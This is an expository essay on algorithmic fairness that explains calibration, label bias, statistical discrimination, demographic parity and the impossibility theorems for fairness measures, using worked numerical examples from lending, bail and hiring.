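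Designers can calibrate a score for more groups, including combinations such as young white women. But they cannot calibrate it for every group unless the system is perfect, because one can always define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would no longer need to know that the score was calibrated.

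Calibration by race still gives the narrower guarantee that a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race could not improve her estimate by considering race. Hu calls this kind of guarantee "cold comfort" to the person being scored, but it rules out one way of misjudging people. Her objection applies equally to the other statistical standards when their supporters use group averages to argue that a system treats individuals fairly.

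### Calibrated scores that exclude people

Calibration also fails to detect some deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and bases its scores only on postcodes. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply. 800 of the white applicants live in the north of a city and 200 in the south, and the numbers are reversed for Black applicants. People with steady incomes have a 5 percent risk of default, and everyone else has a 25 percent risk. In the north, 80 percent of applicants of each race have steady incomes, compared with 50 percent in the south. The average risk is therefore 9 percent in the north and 15 percent in the south.

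The bank scores everyone by these averages and lends to people whose predicted risk of default is below 10 percent. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, since 9 percent of northerners and 15 percent of southerners would default, whatever their race. But it lends to 800 white applicants and only 200 Black ones. Among applicants with steady incomes, it turns away 400 of the 560 who are Black (71 percent) and 100 of the 740 who are white (14 percent).

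If the bank looked at income instead, its scores would still be calibrated by race, but it would make 1,300 loans with a 5 percent default rate rather than 1,000 with a 9 percent rate. By ignoring income, the bank gives up profit to keep Black applicants out, much as American banks once did through redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A designer who left out income by mistake would produce the same scores. An auditor therefore has to check what information the system ignores, as well as whether its scores are calibrated.

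The court could also use the trick in reverse, giving every west-sider a score of 40 percent, the average for that side of the city. The scores would remain calibrated, but with a threshold of 50 percent the court would flag nobody on the west side, not even the 50 people whose true risk is 80 percent.

Label bias causes a different failure, because designers can check calibration only against recorded outcomes. Suppose that police arrest 80 percent of reoffenders in one group and 50 percent in another, and that a score is perfectly calibrated to arrests. A score of 40 percent then means a 50 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and an 80 percent chance in the second. If one person from each group has a 50 percent chance of reoffending, they will score 40 and 25 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent, the court will flag only the person from the more heavily policed group, even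 though the score would pass a calibration test against arrest records. The health program that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar flaw.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think label bias, or error in the recorded outcome, may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Errors in the features are easier to correct as long as the outcome is measured correctly, because a model that includes each person's race can learn how much weight to give an arrest, as in Mayson's example from New Orleans. The model can't make this correction when the outcome itself is wrong. Label bias is less of a problem for lenders than for courts, because a missed payment is exactly the event lenders want to predict.

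## The view that an accurate prediction can still be unjust

Suppose a lender's records are correct and its model predicts missed payments perfectly. The lender will still turn down more people from a poorer group, and the group may be poorer because banks once refused to lend to its members' parents. Some writers think the new refusals are unjust even though the predictions are right, because an earlier wrong helped make the predictions true and a decision based on them extends that wrong.

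Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes this argument about bail by imagining that American courts had a perfectly accurate risk score. In his view, past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that lead to crime, so Black defendants really do reoffend more often, even after allowing for biased arrests. Courts using the score would therefore detain Black defendants at a higher rate. Green says this would punish Black communities for conditions they were unjustly made to live in, even though every prediction was correct. Correcting the data or the target would not close the racial gap, because it is what Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage.

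The argument depends on the factual claim that injustice caused the gap and the moral claim that people who did not cause it should still avoid making it worse. Economists have studied how such a gap can arise and last without any prejudice.

### Statistical discrimination

An employer practises statistical discrimination when it uses a visible trait such as race to estimate something it cannot see, such as skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. The employer in these theories is not prejudiced against any group and only wants to make money.

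In Phelps's model, an employer sees each applicant's test score θ, which measures the applicant's productivity q with some random error. The employer's best estimate is

E(q | θ) = wθ + (1 − w)μ,

where μ is the average productivity of the applicant's group. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the test is more reliable. Suppose w is 0.5, and the average is 60 in one group and 50 in the other. Two applicants who both score 70 get estimates of 65 and 60, so the employer offers the second one less for the same score.

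Equal scores can also lead to different estimates when the groups have the same average. Suppose the average is 60 in both, but the test is less reliable for the second group, perhaps because of a language barrier, so w is 0.5 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. A score of 80 then gives an estimate of 70 for the first group and 65 for the second, while a score of 40 gives 50 and 55. If the employer hires only people with an estimate of at least 70, applicants from the first group need to score 80 and applicants from the second need 100.

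The estimates are accurate on average for each group, so they satisfy calibration. Phelps took the differences between the groups as given, but Arrow explained how employers' own beliefs could create a difference in skill. If employers expect few members of a group to have a skill, they reward its members less for acquiring it, so fewer of them do.

### How employers' beliefs can come true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) turned Arrow's idea into a precise model. Workers belong to group W or group B. Before they meet an employer, they decide whether to train. The employer sees each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained, and then decides whom to promote.

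For example, suppose promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker. The cost of training varies from worker to worker and is evenly distributed between $0 and $10,000 in each group, so the groups start out identical. Trained workers pass the test 40 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 30 percent of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains $5,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $10,000 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes only people who are at least two-thirds likely to be trained.

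Employers happen to believe that 70 percent of W workers have trained, but only 40 percent of B workers:

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom employers believe to be trained | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 82% | 57% |
| Do employers promote workers with unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Trained worker's chance of promotion | 100% | 40% |
| Untrained worker's chance of promotion | 30% | 0% |
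| Value of training to a worker | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who train | 70% | 40% |

The last row matches the first, so the employers' experience confirms what they believed. They promote 79 percent of W workers and 16 percent of B workers. A system trained on their records would learn the same pattern from accurate data. The workers respond to the employers' belief in a way that makes it true, whereas in the policing feedback loop the records became less accurate.

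Coate and Loury point out that an employer is mistaken to blame the gap on some inborn limitation of group B. Even an employer who understands the real cause cannot remove it alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know who will employ them.

A regulator could require employers to treat the same test result the same way in both groups. Suppose 90 percent of workers belong to group W. A worker of unknown group with an unclear result is then about 80 percent likely to be trained, so employers would promote everyone with that result. Training would become worth $7,000 to B workers too, and 70 percent of them would train. Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce this rule, because the regulator would have to see everything the employer knew about each worker. That is easier when the employer uses software that stores its inputs.

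They therefore study a rule that requires employers to promote the same share of each group. In this example, the rule leads fewer B workers to train. Because W workers are so numerous, employers lose least by still promoting 79 percent of them and raising the rate for group B to match. To do this, they must promote half of the B workers who fail the test. An untrained B worker now has a 65 percent chance of promotion, so training adds only 35 percentage points and is worth $3,500. The share of B workers who train falls from 40 to 35 percent, employers have to promote more of those who fail, and the share keeps falling until it settles at 30 percent. The promotion rates are now equal, but employers have more reason than before for their low opinion of group B.

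The same rule can also end the stereotype permanently. Coate and Loury prove that it will under certain conditions, and suggest as a rough guide that these hold when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, by Carlin, Kidd and Pot, reports laboratory experiments that easily reproduced this outcome, and in which people invested more than the theory predicted. Coate and Loury's model proves that accurate beliefs can keep a gap going, but we can't use it to measure how much of any real gap arose this way.

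### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

Coate and Loury's employers harm B workers by refusing to promote them, but some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu discusses Spencer, a waiter who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. He concludes that the Black customer at his table will tip badly. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that Spencer has no ill will and has read the evidence correctly. She says a society shaped by racism may produce evidence that favours racist beliefs. She thinks Spencer still wrongs the customer, and that locating the wrong only in what he does, such as giving worse service, misses the subtler and more common forms of racism.

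Basu asks her readers to assume that Spencer does something wrong, and argues only about where the wrong lies. Readers who think he has done nothing wrong will find little in the paper to change their minds. In a later paper, *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) suggests that how much evidence a belief needs to be justified depends on what is morally at stake. On this view, Spencer would need more evidence than he has.

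The philosopher Georgi Gardiner replies that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that racist beliefs do not. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), she thinks they often come from mistakes in statistical reasoning. If 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another tip badly, for example, most people in both groups tip well, and Spencer has no good reason to expect a bad tip from this customer. But her reply doesn't cover the belief that this customer has a 40 percent chance of tipping badly. The figures support that belief if Spencer knows nothing else about him, and risk scores are probability estimates of the same kind.

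Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, use degrees of confidence to argue against the idea that moral stakes raise the standard of evidence. In an example they borrow, you have given up drinking, a colleague spills wine on your sleeve, and your partner smells it when you get home. Suppose your partner's confidence that you are drinking again rises from 10 to 80 percent, which is still short of outright belief. You would be hurt for much the same reason as if your partner had been sure. A higher standard for outright belief cannot explain this, and it is hard to argue that your partner had a duty to stay at 10 percent after smelling the wine.

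Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs in themselves wrong nobody. Your partner can still wrong you through something close to the belief, such as failing to hear your explanation or look for more evidence. By the same reasoning, a court does not wrong a defendant by estimating his risk at 60 percent, but it may owe him a closer look before it jails him. Their reply does not affect Green's argument about bail, because Green objects to how courts use the scores.

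### Two assumptions about recorded data

Whether a gap in the records should affect a decision depends partly on what one thinks the gap means. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision is supposed to depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that stand in for them. A college may care about perseverance, for example, but it has only a questionnaire about perseverance. To get from the data to the qualities, one has to assume something, and they describe two common assumptions:

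- "What you see is what you get": the data reflect the qualities that matter, so people who look similar on paper really are similar.
- "We're all equal": the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any gap between them in the data is an artefact.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives simpler versions of both assumptions. The first is that the recorded outcome, Y, equals the true outcome, Y′, for everyone. The second is that Y′ has the same distribution in every group. Both are hard to check because Y′ usually can't be measured.

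Suppose applicants to a college average 600 on an admissions test in one group and 550 in the other. If scores accurately reflect ability, an applicant with 600 is stronger than one with 550, whichever groups they come from, and the college should treat equal scores equally. If the two groups are instead equally able on average, the college should admit the same share of both. Friedler and colleagues prove that each standard gives the right result under its own assumption and show that it can go wrong under the other.

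The gap may also be partly real and partly created by the test. If 20 of the 50 points are real and the test creates the other 30, a college that treats equal scores equally puts the second group at a 30-point disadvantage, while one that admits the same share of each group gives it a 20-point advantage.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the disagreement over whether an accurate prediction can be unjust is about assumptions, though people often describe it as a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Calibration, for instance, compares groups, but it fits the assumption that the data can be taken at face value.

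Friedler and colleagues add that "we're all equal" has a second meaning. In this sense, the groups may really differ by the time they apply, but only because of things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school, so the college should treat them as if they were alike. The mathematics is the same for both meanings, but better evidence could refute the claim that a test mismeasures one group, while the claim that a college should disregard the effects of bad schools is a moral view about who should bear those effects, which evidence could not refute. The economist John Roemer, whom Friedler and colleagues cite, says the disagreement is partly about when in life to equalize opportunity. Someone who thinks this should happen before university will hold adults responsible for their results, while someone who thinks it should happen at admission will not.

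### Demographic parity

The standard that follows from "we're all equal" is demographic parity, or equal selection rates for every group. With Ŷ = 1 for selection and A for the group, as before, the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The formula for demographic parity does not contain the recorded outcome Y. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as a reason for its popularity, because an auditor can check the measure without knowing who would really have succeeded. The measure is therefore useful when the labels are biased. The company whose managers underrated one of two equally able groups would have passed a calibration test while promoting nobody from that group, but it would have failed demographic parity.

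The best argument for parity where the records are accurate is that the way people are selected affects the skills they develop. In the good outcome of Coate and Loury's model, equal promotion rates give both groups the same reason to train, the skill gap closes, and the government can then drop the rule. No standard that takes the existing gap as given would require employers to equalize promotion rates.

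The usual objection is that a perfect predictor fails the test whenever base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank with 6,000 mortgage applicants with long work histories, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 younger applicants, of whom 200 would. A perfect predictor selects 33 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. To raise the younger group's share to 33 percent, the bank would have to select 667 people, at least 467 of whom would not repay on time. To lower the older group's share to 10 percent, it would have to turn away 1,400 people who would have repaid on time.

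Green would not accept this as a general objection, because he argues that even a perfect predictor can perpetuate an injustice. But the mortgage example is difficult for his view. Bargh and colleagues suppose that the older group repays more often because its income is higher and more stable. That difference need not result from injustice, and a loan that people cannot repay may harm them. Parity is easier to defend when the gap between groups has an unjust cause and being selected helps people overcome it.

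An employer can also meet the standard by choosing carelessly within one group, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out about banks. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 30 of them well qualified. A firm hires 20 well-qualified people from the first group and 20 people at random from the second, of whom about 6 will be well qualified. The selection rates are equal, but the firm has passed over about 24 good candidates in the second group, and the poor results of the people it hired from that group may convince managers that the group is less able. Friedler and colleagues discuss a version from Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an employer invites unqualified minority candidates to interview and then hires only white ones. They answer that an auditor should compare final hires instead of interviews. That comparison exposes the sham interviews but not the careless hiring. Coate and Loury's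 employers met the rule in a similar way when they promoted B workers who had failed the test.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis from June 2026, adds that equal selection rates can hide two biases that cancel out. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that selection rates match even though individuals in the two groups face different rules. Checking for equal rates can also raise false alarms. If a system selects half of all applicants but only 3 of the 10 in a small subgroup, the shortfall may well be luck, since 3 or fewer would be selected about 17 percent of the time by chance. For larger groups, the thesis proposes testing whether group membership still affects people's ranking after allowing for relevant features such as education. Someone who thinks unequal schools caused the gap will object that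 allowing for education leaves the injustice they are worried about out of the test.

The thesis also criticises the habit of judging predictions one person at a time. Its example is a navigation system that optimises routes for a city's traffic as a whole and so diverts passing customers from shops in certain neighbourhoods. All of its travel times could be correct. The harm comes from the system's purpose and the city's layout, so an audit of its predictions would not find it.

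### Changing the decision instead of the score

Green reaches a similar conclusion about courts. He thinks the choice between fairness measures seems so painful because people treat everything around the decision as fixed. A risk score is harmful because society has treated one group in ways that raise its risk, and because the court jails people for being high-risk. Green would change those two conditions before adjusting the formula.

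Green's first proposal is to reduce the difference in risk itself. He cites research finding that access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and he would also repeal laws that were made to control minorities. His second proposal is to reduce the harm to defendants who receive high scores. Several places have stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no rise in reoffending. Others respond to high risk with practical support. Green also cites a study in which detention reduced crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. If that is generally true, releasing people reduces safety less than courts think.

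He applies the same reasoning to universities. Better schools for Black children would narrow the gap in grades, and more ways to live comfortably without a degree would make a rejection less damaging. An admissions office would then have less need to choose between a uniform standard and special treatment.

Green does see a use for algorithms. Several American states use them to clear old criminal records, and other algorithms could find people who need help with housing or benefits. He would still use the statistical measures where the gap does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not reinforce one.

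However, the person making the decision does not control most of these reforms. A judge cannot improve the schools before a bail hearing, and she still needs some way to treat the defendants fairly. Replacing punishment with help does not remove the problem either, as long as help is scarce. The health program that predicted cost instead of illness offered only extra care, and it still gave too few places to Black patients.

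## Whether the standards of fairness can be met together

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions about the fairness of COMPAS because ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared how reliable the scores were. Within a year of ProPublica's article, researchers proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable when two groups have different base rates.

### When flags are equally reliable

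Chouldechova proved it for flags, and the proof only requires counting. Suppose a court deals with N defendants from one group, and a share p of them will reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The court correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) reoffenders and wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR other people. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. So

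(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must be higher too. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 30 percent in each:

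| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 280 |
| Everyone flagged | 583 | 467 |
| People wrongly flagged | 233 | 187 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 31% |

The second group has fewer wrong flags and more harmless people to share them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the usual conclusion that all three measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the system is perfect. This is slightly too strong. If a court flagged half the reoffenders in each group and nobody else, it would miss the other half, yet both groups would have a PPV of 100 percent, an FPR of zero and an FNR of 50 percent. The proof requires that some flags are right and some are wrong.

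A designer therefore has to let at least one of the three measures differ between groups, and Chouldechova calculates the effect in Broward County. If flags had to be right for 59 percent of flagged people of each race, and the false positive rate for Black defendants had to fall to the white level, the system would miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. She thinks it may sometimes be better to equalize both error rates and let the PPV differ, because letting either error rate differ instead tends to help people who won't reoffend at the expense of those who will, or the reverse. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had both matched its rates for white defendants, its flags would have been right for about 70 percent of the Black defendants flagged and 59 percent of the white ones.

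### The same evidence with different starting odds

The formula is easier to understand when rearranged:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − FNR)/FPR].

The left side is the odds that a flagged person will reoffend. The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone looked at the flag, and the second measures how strong the flag is as evidence. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

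The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. Suppose a blood test detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, a positive result is right 90 percent of the time. In a general screening program where one person in ten is ill, it is right only half the time. The test has the same error rates in both places, but a positive result is less reliable in the screening program because a smaller share of the people tested are ill.

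Equalized odds makes a flag equally strong evidence in every group. The court with defendants from two sides of a city used a lottery to give both sides a false positive rate of 30 percent and a true positive rate of 70 percent. A flag therefore multiplied a defendant's odds of reoffending by 7/3 on either side. Because half the east-siders and 40 percent of the west-siders would reoffend, the flags were right 70 percent of the time on the east side and 61 percent on the west. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a simulation of two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Equalizing their error rates reduced the share of flags that were right in the second group from 68.5 to 53.9 percent, and overall accuracy from 75.1 to 72.9 percent.

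To make flags equally reliable, by contrast, the court needs stronger evidence to flag someone from the group with the lower base rate. In the table above, a flag multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the first group and by 2.25 in the second, which has the lower base rate.

### The proof for scores

Courts often see a risk score instead of a flag. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds two conditions to calibration within groups. The average score among people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who will not. These conditions extend equalized odds to scores.

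Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If a score is calibrated, it matches the rate of the outcome at every level, so the average score in a group must equal its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

The two further conditions say that x and y are the same in both groups, so the equation must hold for both base rates at once. With base rates of 50 and 40 percent, this means

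0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4.

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting this into the second gives y = 1, so x = 0. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same answer, because the equation can be rewritten as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Unless y is 1, x/(1 − y) must equal p/(1 − p), which is impossible for both groups because p differs between them while x and y do not. Since no score can be below 0 or above 1, these averages mean that everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, so the system predicts perfectly.

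The city court's scores of 20, 50 and 80 percent are all correct, but they don't perfectly predict who will reoffend. People who won't reoffend have an average score of 38 percent on the east side and 32 percent on the west. Those who will reoffend average 62 percent on the east side and 52.5 percent on the west. Both gaps disadvantage the east side, even though the court hasn't overestimated anyone's risk.

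This second theorem applies even when flags are never wrong, because calibration also covers people without a flag. If the court with two groups of 1,000 flagged half the reoffenders in each group and nobody else, 250 of the 750 unflagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 200 of 800 in the second. An unflagged person's risk would be 33 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second.

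When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that score is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. More informative scores may still fail to meet all three. In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms had equal base rates and calibrated scores but different error rates.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score can satisfy only a relaxed version of equalized odds, with one constraint on errors instead of two. That constraint could be that people who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, or that some weighted total of the two kinds of error is the same in both.

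The method makes the scores less accurate for the group with the lower error. It replaces the scores of some of that group's members, chosen at random, with the group's average score. This preserves calibration because a random sample of the group reoffends at the group's base rate.

West-siders who won't reoffend have an average score of 32 percent. To raise this to the east side's 38 percent, the court would have to pick 228 of the 300 west-siders at random, ignore everything it knows about them and score them all 40 percent. This would equalize the averages for people who won't reoffend, but nobody on the east side would get a better score. The average for west-side reoffenders would also fall from 52.5 to 43 percent, against 62 percent on the east side, so the gap between the two sides' reoffenders would double.

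Pleiss and colleagues call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", but they prove that no other method meets the same requirements with fewer errors if the scores for the worse-served group cannot be improved. The method failed on the COMPAS data because it could not raise the average score of white defendants who did not reoffend to match that of their Black counterparts. With calibrated scores, that average can be no higher than the white base rate, which it reaches when every white defendant gets the same score, and the Black average was already higher. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that better predictions for Black defendants, from more data or more relevant features, would help most.

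### Adding demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with each of the other two standards. It conflicts with calibration because a group's calibrated scores average out to its base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score.

Bargh and colleagues studied the conflict with equalized odds. The share of a group that a system selects is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

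where TPR is the true positive rate. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR). Parity requires this to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, a bank would be as likely to approve people who will default as people who will repay, and it might as well draw names from a hat. The proof is correct, but McNamara's formula for the gap in flags already implies the result, and Bargh and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had reported it.

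They contribute a clear example and a warning to auditors. In their mortgage example, 33 percent of the older applicants and 10 percent of the younger ones would repay on time. The bank has three options:

| | Older: TPR | Younger: TPR | Older: FPR | Younger: FPR | Older: selected | Younger: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
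| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 30% |

An auditor who does not know who would have repaid can see only the last two columns. To that auditor, the second row looks unfair and the third looks fair, even though the third has a large difference in false positive rates. Bargh and colleagues say that Dutch studies of student grants and criminal justice have relied on parity in this way, and that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends it for assessing risk profiles. They urge auditors to check for differences in base rates before interpreting the result.

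Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive all three pairwise conflicts from one equation, and their proofs also hold up. The equation also yields a minimum amount of unfairness for decisions that are neither random nor perfect:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

In the mortgage example, the base rates differ by 23 points. Under equalized odds, the true positive rate is 40 points higher than the false positive rate, so the gaps in selection rates and error rates must total at least 9 points. Equalized odds removes the gap in error rates, which leaves a 9-point gap in selection rates. The bank can reduce one gap by increasing the other, but it can bring the total below 9 points only by selecting less accurately.

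### Coming close to all the standards

These theorems rule out exact equality, which few employers or courts would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Real base rates are often fairly close. For a calibrated score, the larger of the two gaps in average scores must be at least

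gap in base rates × [1 − (y − x)],

with x and y taken from either group. On the city court's figures for the west side, this is 10 × (1 − 0.21), or about 8 points. The required gap can never exceed the gap in base rates, and it shrinks as predictions improve.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for flags that could nearly meet the standards together. They used a computer to list every combination of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. When the rates had to be equal for both groups, 3,640 combinations were possible across all the base rates they tried. When the rates could differ by up to 10 points, 199,314 were possible. When they could differ by up to 5 points, there were still many solutions if the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially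 if both base rates were near 50 percent.

They then took five real datasets and asked whether it was possible to select a given share of the people, 30 percent of them wrongly, with all three measures nearly equal between groups. Some of their results were:

| Outcome predicted | Groups compared | Gap in base rates | Shares of people for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Men and women | 3 points | Any |
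| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Rural and urban | 12 points | 5 to 90% |
| Travel time, New York | Racial groups | 21 points | 5 to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Men and women | 45 points | 5 to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural and urban | 18 points | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Men and women | 6 points | None |

The gap in base rates is evidently not the only factor. The two tasks without a solution had low overall base rates, 11 and 7 percent.

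This experiment proves less than the paper's title suggests, because the computer used everyone's actual outcome to decide whom to select. It shows that a suitable list of people exists, but not that anyone could draw it up beforehand. The paper's neatest formula also concerns an easier problem, in which overall accuracy replaces PPV. A system that is wrong about 20 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else is 80 percent accurate whatever the base rate, so the two error rates and accuracy can each be exactly equal across groups without perfect prediction.

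Even so, the city court can come close to meeting all three standards using only the scores it has. Suppose it flags all 50 west-siders with an 80 percent risk and a random 60 of the 100 east-siders with that risk. Flags are right 80 percent of the time on both sides. The false negative rates are 68 percent in the east and 67 percent in the west, and the false positive rates are 8 and 6 percent. All three measures agree to within about 2 points, although the base rates differ by 10 points.

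As a result, the court misses two-thirds of reoffenders. It also releases 40 dangerous east-siders by lottery while flagging every west-sider with the same risk, which Corbett-Davies and Goel would consider unfair. Bell and colleagues likewise found that solutions are easier to reach when a system selects fewer people. Near-equality on these three measures is therefore realistic for an employer filling a few posts from a large pool, but much less attractive to a court that wants to catch most reoffenders.

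### Whether fairness requires all of them

The theorems create a dilemma only for someone who thinks fairness requires standards from both sides. If Hedden is right that calibration is the only one of these measures that fairness might require, a calibrated score with unequal error rates violates no requirement of fairness. A supporter of equalized odds can likewise accept unequal predictive values. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside because it is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

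This reply is mathematically sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute over COMPAS. Harmless defendants still have an interest in a low false positive rate, and judges still have an interest in a reliable flag, even if fairness requires only one of these. The theorems show that a court may have to give up some of one to serve the other.

### Whose base rates

The p in the proofs is the recorded base rate, which label bias can distort. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 400 in each will reoffend. In each group, a system flags 280 of those 400 and 180 of the other 600, so every measure is equal across the groups. Now suppose that police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 percent in the second, whether or not the system flagged them. The recorded base rates are then 36 and 24 percent. According to the records, 55 percent of flags are correct in the first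 group and 37 percent in the second, and the false positive rates are 32.5 and 38 percent. An auditor would see a conflict between the standards that exists only in the arrest data, and might make the system treat the groups differently to reduce that apparent conflict.

Bad records can also hide a conflict between standards of fairness. If 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of another reoffend, and police catch 80 percent of the first group's reoffenders and 60 percent of the second's, both groups have a recorded reoffending rate of 24 percent.

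For the same reason, a designer cannot get around the theorems by editing the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The usual measures appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 percent when they used data from audit studies, which test employers directly.

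The proofs are valid for any set of outcomes, so label bias does not refute them. But because of that bias, unequal arrest rates alone are not enough to establish a trade-off between real fairness and real accuracy.

### Two broader claims from 2026

In their main theorem, Smola and Smola go beyond the pairwise conflicts and state that no finite checklist of measures can certify a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ in any way, some further measure will reveal a difference. They conclude that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm".

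The theorem's mathematics is right, but its conclusion depends on counting every difference between the groups' data as unfairness. If older mortgage applicants have longer work histories, a measure that compares work histories will show a "violation", whatever the bank does with the information. The theorem is a sensible warning that passing a checklist doesn't prove fairness. It cannot show where the fault lies in a real system, because someone must first decide which differences matter.

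Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that learning itself produces disparity even when the data are clean. By the first theorem, if every possible system has at least a certain error rate for one group, any system with equal error rates across groups must have at least that error rate overall. For example, suppose the best possible system is wrong about 20 percent of one group and 5 percent of another group of the same size, or 12.5 percent overall. A system with equal error rates would have to be wrong about at least 20 percent of both groups. The proof is correct, but it forces a trade-off only when one group is harder to predict. If the best system were wrong about 10 percent of each group, the error rates would already be equal, with no increase in overall error. A similar theorem about models that are too simple for one group is correct with the same qualification.

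Than's second theorem does not support the claim made for it, because it does not rule out equal error between groups. It proves that, for any learning method, there are cases in which the average ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least 1/4. Perfect equality is a ratio of 1, which satisfies that bound. Than's claim that strict fairness can require exponentially more data does not follow either, because it is derived from a lower limit on error that applies to every learning method, whether or not the method is required to be fair.

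### When several measures improve together

These results limit what the best possible system can do. Most systems fall short of that limit, so a gain on one measure need not be a loss on another. Pleiss and colleagues point out that when a score is calibrated, a group's two kinds of error rise and fall together. If one calibrated score gives a lower average than another to people in the group who won't reoffend, it also gives a higher average to those who will.

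Better information can produce this kind of gain. If the city court kept its 50 percent threshold but learned exactly which of the people at 50 percent would reoffend, the gap in false positive rates between the two sides would fall from 13 points to 8, and the gap in how often flags are right would fall from 5 points to 3. The gap in false negative rates would stay at 12 points.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, found something similar without using new information. They developed a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value together. In their experiments, it improved fairness across the three standards with little loss of performance.

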